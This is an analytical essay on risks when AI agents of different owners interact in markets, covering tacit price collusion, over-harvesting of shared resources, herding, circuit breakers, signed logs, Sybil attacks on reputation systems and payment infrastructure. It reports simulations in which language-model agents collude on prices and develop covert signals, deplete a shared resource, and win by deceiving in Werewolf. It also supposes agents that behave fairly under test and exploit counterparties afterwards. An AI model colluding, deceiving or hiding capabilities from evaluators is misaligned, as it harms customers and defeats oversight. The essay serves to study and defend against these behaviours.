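Reid and colleagues quote roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations, which is close to the last figure. The abstract of the published paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) gives no percentages but reports that margins in these markets rose only if all the stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

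The pattern of margin changes is stronger evidence than any one percentage. In the 2021 version, margins did not change significantly at stations with no local competitor, and did not change at all in two-station markets where only one station adopted the software. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the software learning over time. Where both had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

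The software did not use language models, and the researchers could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same product. If the stations had, the supplier's software might have coordinated them. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to find out which stations use which software.

For language models, the evidence comes from simulations. Reid and colleagues cite one in which agents built on language models also settled on high prices. They also cite Buscemi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o agents playing repeated games could develop simple signals of the kind hidden collusion would require. Neither result shows how often sellers' agents collude in a real market.

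A seller has little reason to stop its agent from colluding, because it profits from the higher prices its customers pay. Even if the seller reads its agent's reasoning and finds "rivals always match our cuts", it may leave the agent alone. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to require sellers to monitor their agents and share the results. The marketplace would also look for matching price rises across sellers, which is a group control. It would have to compare these rises with costs, since more expensive crude oil can make every filling station raise its prices without collusion.

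### Running down a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another by each taking a little too much. Suppose five agents, each owned by a different company, fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the remaining stock doubles each month up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the stock recovers fully. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and the stock recovers to 50. If each then takes 10 tonnes the next month, an amount that was sustainable before, the lake is left empty.

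Piatti and colleagues tested language models on problems of this kind in GovSim, which simulates fishing, grazing and pollution. Reid and colleagues report that, under neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. GovSim dates from 2024, so its results may not hold for current models. The results also depend on the instructions, since an agent that isn't told to use the resource sustainably may not try to.

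If a company tells its agents to use less of a shared resource, it may only leave more for other owners' agents. Reid and colleagues cite earlier work by Leibo and colleagues on such dilemmas, in which agents that see others taking too much may take more themselves. People have sustained shared fisheries and pastures for long periods through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations, but someone has to enforce these measures on everyone.

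In the example, a quota of 10 tonnes per agent would protect the lake. Like the purchasing agents' request limits, it works only while the number of agents stays the same. If each company registers a second agent, ten agents can take all 100 tonnes without breaking a rule. The operator therefore has to set quotas per owner, which requires knowing who owns each agent.

### Many agents reacting to one signal

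Agents that follow the same sensible rule can destabilise a market even if they don't communicate or compete for a resource. Suppose 100 buyer agents choose between two sellers each day. Each seller charges $100 plus 10 cents for every buyer it had the day before, and every agent moves to the cheaper seller. Seller A starts with 45 buyers and seller B with 55.

| Day | A's buyers if all may switch | Next prices (A / B) | A's buyers if ten may switch | Next prices (A / B) |
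|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | $104.50 / $105.50 | 45 | $104.50 / $105.50 |
| 1 | 100 | $110 / $100 | 55 | $105.50 / $104.50 |
| 2 | 0 | $100 / $110 | 45 | $104.50 / $105.50 |
| 3 | 100 | $110 / $100 | 55 | $105.50 / $104.50 |

If every agent may switch each day, A's demand soon swings by 100 buyers a day, and A needs enough staff and stock for 100 customers on days when it may have none. If only a tenth of the agents may switch each day, the swing is 10 buyers. The limit also delays useful changes. If all 100 buyers were with B and A became permanently cheaper, moving them to A would take ten days.

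The marketplace could enforce the limit as a group control by letting through only the first ten switches each day. Each buyer could instead program its own agent to switch with a probability of one in ten, which is a per-agent control with a similar effect. But in the calmer market, an agent that ignores the rule can always buy at $104.50, while others sometimes pay $105.50. Every owner therefore has a small reason to drop the rule, and if they all do, the large swings return.

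Reid and colleagues describe a similar but hypothetical cycle among agents that shop for insurance or energy. The closest real precedent they give is the 2010 stock market crash described earlier, which did not involve language models.

### Slowing or halting a market

Operators can make markets less volatile by slowing them down. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, so that sellers and regulators have time to respond. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on proposals to tax high-frequency trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, a negotiation of 50 messages would cost 5 cents, while an agent that sent a million messages to wear down its counterparties would pay $1,000.

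Fees can also protect shared data. If agents fill a common database with near-copies of existing entries, everyone's searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge an agent more to add an entry that is 95% redundant than one that adds something new. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to vary with the task.

Rules on timing can have unwelcome effects. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) discusses a German rule that allows petrol stations only one price increase a day, at noon. Austria introduced the idea first. Some studies of the Austrian rule found benefits, others found higher profit margins for oil companies, and a recent one found no statistically significant effect on prices. DICE, a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf, reports that German petrol margins have risen by about six cents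 a litre on average since the German rule took effect.

The rule may not have caused the increase, because a conflict involving Iran was also affecting fuel prices. The rule also differs from the delays that Reid and colleagues propose, because it restricts price increases, while the delays would slow transactions in general. Still, a marketplace should test such a rule on a small scale before imposing it on every seller.

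Circuit breakers are emergency controls that pause trading on stock exchanges after a sudden fall in prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version for agents that responds in stages. It would first raise costs for unusually fast agents or limit their requests, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group's use of a disproportionate share of a resource. Trading would resume fully once the operator had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

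Reid and colleagues want operators to keep the triggers secret so that agents cannot stay just below them. But then participants cannot check whether the operator applies the same triggers to everyone.

A marketplace can install a circuit breaker by itself, but the agents it halts may continue on another marketplace. Stopping a failure that spreads across marketplaces, tool registries and identity services would require their operators to act together. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought these operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted the others' business.

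### Joining records and testing together

The insurer's log might record an agreed repair price of $2,400 while the repair shop's log records $2,800. To prevent such disagreements, Reid and colleagues propose that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before they commit, so that software can compare the statements and stop the deal if they differ. Each company would also sign the record of its agents' actions with a cryptographic key and link it to an identity that the other company can check. The company could not later deny having vouched for the record, although the signature would not prove that the record is true.

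Tomašev and colleagues would link the entries so that later changes can be detected. Each entry would contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous entry. If the repair shop changed an old price, the code in the next entry would no longer match the changed entry. The shop could hide the change by recomputing all the later codes, so another party has to keep a copy of a recent one.

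Joint testing is harder to arrange because the insurer cannot run the repair shop's agent in its own test environment. It can build substitutes, but these will behave as the insurer expects repair shops' agents to behave, and the test should check that expectation. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared environment where several companies enter their own agents and see the results. Researchers are developing such environments, but these need more work before independent companies can register their agents for joint tests.

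Even then, a company may want to hide what its agent can do. An agent could bargain fairly during the test and exploit its counterparties afterwards. Tests can't prove that an agent lacks a capability, however many are run, although one example is enough to show that it has one. Test results also become outdated as new agents join the market.

Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities themselves test pricing software in a simulated market and flag it if it punishes rivals for cutting prices. They also point out that authorities could inspect the rules in the software's code, which they cannot do with an unspoken understanding between people. That advantage largely disappears with a language model, because its code contains no pricing rules. The simulated market would still be useful, but authorities would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, in which sellers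 also match price cuts.

### Why reputation fails when identities are cheap

When no shared rules apply, an agent has to decide whether to trust a stranger, and language models seem to do this badly. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players try to deceive the others. The deceiving agents won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

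A reputation system would let an agent check how a seller treated earlier customers, but a dishonest seller can invent customers by registering many false identities, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose a seller cheats all three of its real customers, and they report it. The seller then registers 97 more agents, which each report a successful purchase. If the system counts every agent, 97% of the reports are positive. If it counts each owner once and ignores owners' reports about their own agents, only the three negative reports remain.

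Moltbook, the social network for agents, has 1.5 million agents and 17,000 identified owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. This ratio does not prove abuse, since people can have good reasons to run many agents and the researchers may have missed some owners. But a reputation system that counted agents on Moltbook rather than owners could easily count one person's opinion dozens of times.

When new identities are easy to create, bad reputations are also ineffective, because a seller can abandon its identity and start again. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents pay a deposit before high-stakes tasks and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. If the system catches half of all frauds, the deposit has to exceed $20,000 to deter a fraud that would bring in $10,000. Many small companies could not afford that. Tomašev and colleagues would also let an AI overseer decide whether an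 agent is at fault, so honest companies could lose their deposits because of its mistakes.

Tying each agent to a verified owner is more direct, but a seller with one real identity can still complete fifty honest $20 sales and then cheat on a $20,000 one. Reid and colleagues also report that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise reputations. They say that no deployed reputation system both resists false identities and corrects for this bias.

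The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues draw a comparison with Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that made encrypted connections nearly universal by issuing certificates to websites. An equivalent for agents would be harder to run because it would have to verify who owns each agent, whereas Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address.

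Cancelling a credential is also difficult without a common issuer. If one organisation issues all credentials, anyone who deals with an agent can ask it whether the agent's credential is still valid. In an open network with many issuers, an issuer does not know everyone who might rely on a credential, so it cannot warn them all. Current decentralised systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. With one-hour credentials, an agent that runs for 90 days needs 2,160 of them and, as with expiring permissions inside a company, depends on the renewal system for the whole run.

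### What operates today

Payment systems are the most developed shared infrastructure for agents of different owners. Reid and colleagues describe several schemes, and the table lists where each falls on the maturity scale.

| Scheme | Maturity | Who has adopted it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay, which shows merchants and banks that an agent is paying | Shipped | Available in Australia since January 2026 to holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards | Whether the seller's agent deals fairly |
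| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Stripe's wallet for agents | Shipped | Visa and Stripe launched them around the same time | The same |
| Web Bot Auth, with which an agent identifies itself to websites | Available to use | Voluntary | Agents that do not identify themselves |
| Marketplace rules on automated pricing | In use | Sellers on Amazon, among others | Tacit collusion that the operator does not detect |
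| Joint fraud detection by banks through Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks | Trial in 2025 | 13 banks | Frauds that do not show up in shared patterns |
| Project NANDA at MIT, a registry with reputation scores from many operators | In development | Not yet in general use | False or coordinated reports |

These launches show that companies can use the schemes, but they don't show how many do or how well the schemes prevent harm. Circuit breakers that work across marketplaces, reliable ways to cancel credentials on open networks, and reputation systems that resist false identities are still proposals.

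Many commercial systems have an agent on only one side. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for companies such as DHL, but their counterparts are mostly human. Advocates of shared infrastructure are therefore partly preparing for markets that do not exist yet. They can reply that common standards will be harder to adopt once each company has built its own.

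### Objections to shared infrastructure

A company can avoid much of the risk without joining shared infrastructure if it treats every unknown agent as hostile and permits its own agent very few actions. Reid and colleagues recommend this for companies that operate outside shared rules. This approach protects the company, but not customers who pay collusive prices or other users of an exhausted resource.

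Shared infrastructure could also make collusion easier. Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes in real time since 2013, partly because regulators suspected tacit collusion. The data helped drivers find cheap petrol, but Clark and Ershov point out that pricing software could also learn from the data and use them to monitor every rival. A marketplace that published its agents' transactions could create the same problem. It could instead send the data only to a monitor, or publish them after a delay.

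Competition law is of limited help against tacit collusion, because in most countries it targets communication between competitors, which tacit collusion does not involve. But software that competitors share has been challenged in court. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, of helping them coordinate on higher rents. Companies that build joint infrastructure for their agents would have to make sure it does not pass commercially sensitive information between them.

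Privacy is another concern, since joint logs and verified owners would reveal who trades with whom. Cryptographic methods can limit what a company discloses. A buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money without revealing the balance. The banks in Swift's trial improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But a monitor that looks for collusion has to see actual prices, so the participants have to trust someone with those prices.

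That gives the operator considerable power. An operator that also runs agents of its own could exclude competitors or use their data. Several independent registries would reduce this risk, but they would make it harder to cancel credentials everywhere and to notice when one owner has registered under many names. Power may also become concentrated if there are no shared rules. Reid and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that more capable agents obtain significantly better terms in negotiations. The owners of those agents could spend the profits on even better ones.

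The incentives to join are also weak. Suppose a safety check adds 2 cents to the cost of a 50-cent task. A buyer who cannot tell whether an agent runs the check will choose the cheaper agent, so careful sellers lose business. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful sellers charge more, but they admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. A commercial platform also has no reason to issue identities to agents it does not control.

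A marketplace can make verified identity a condition of entry, which works as long as agents need access to the marketplace. Payment networks are probably the best place to start, because an agent that pays by card has to accept their terms. They could require every such agent to have a verified owner, but this would cover only agents that buy things, not the sellers' agents that set prices.
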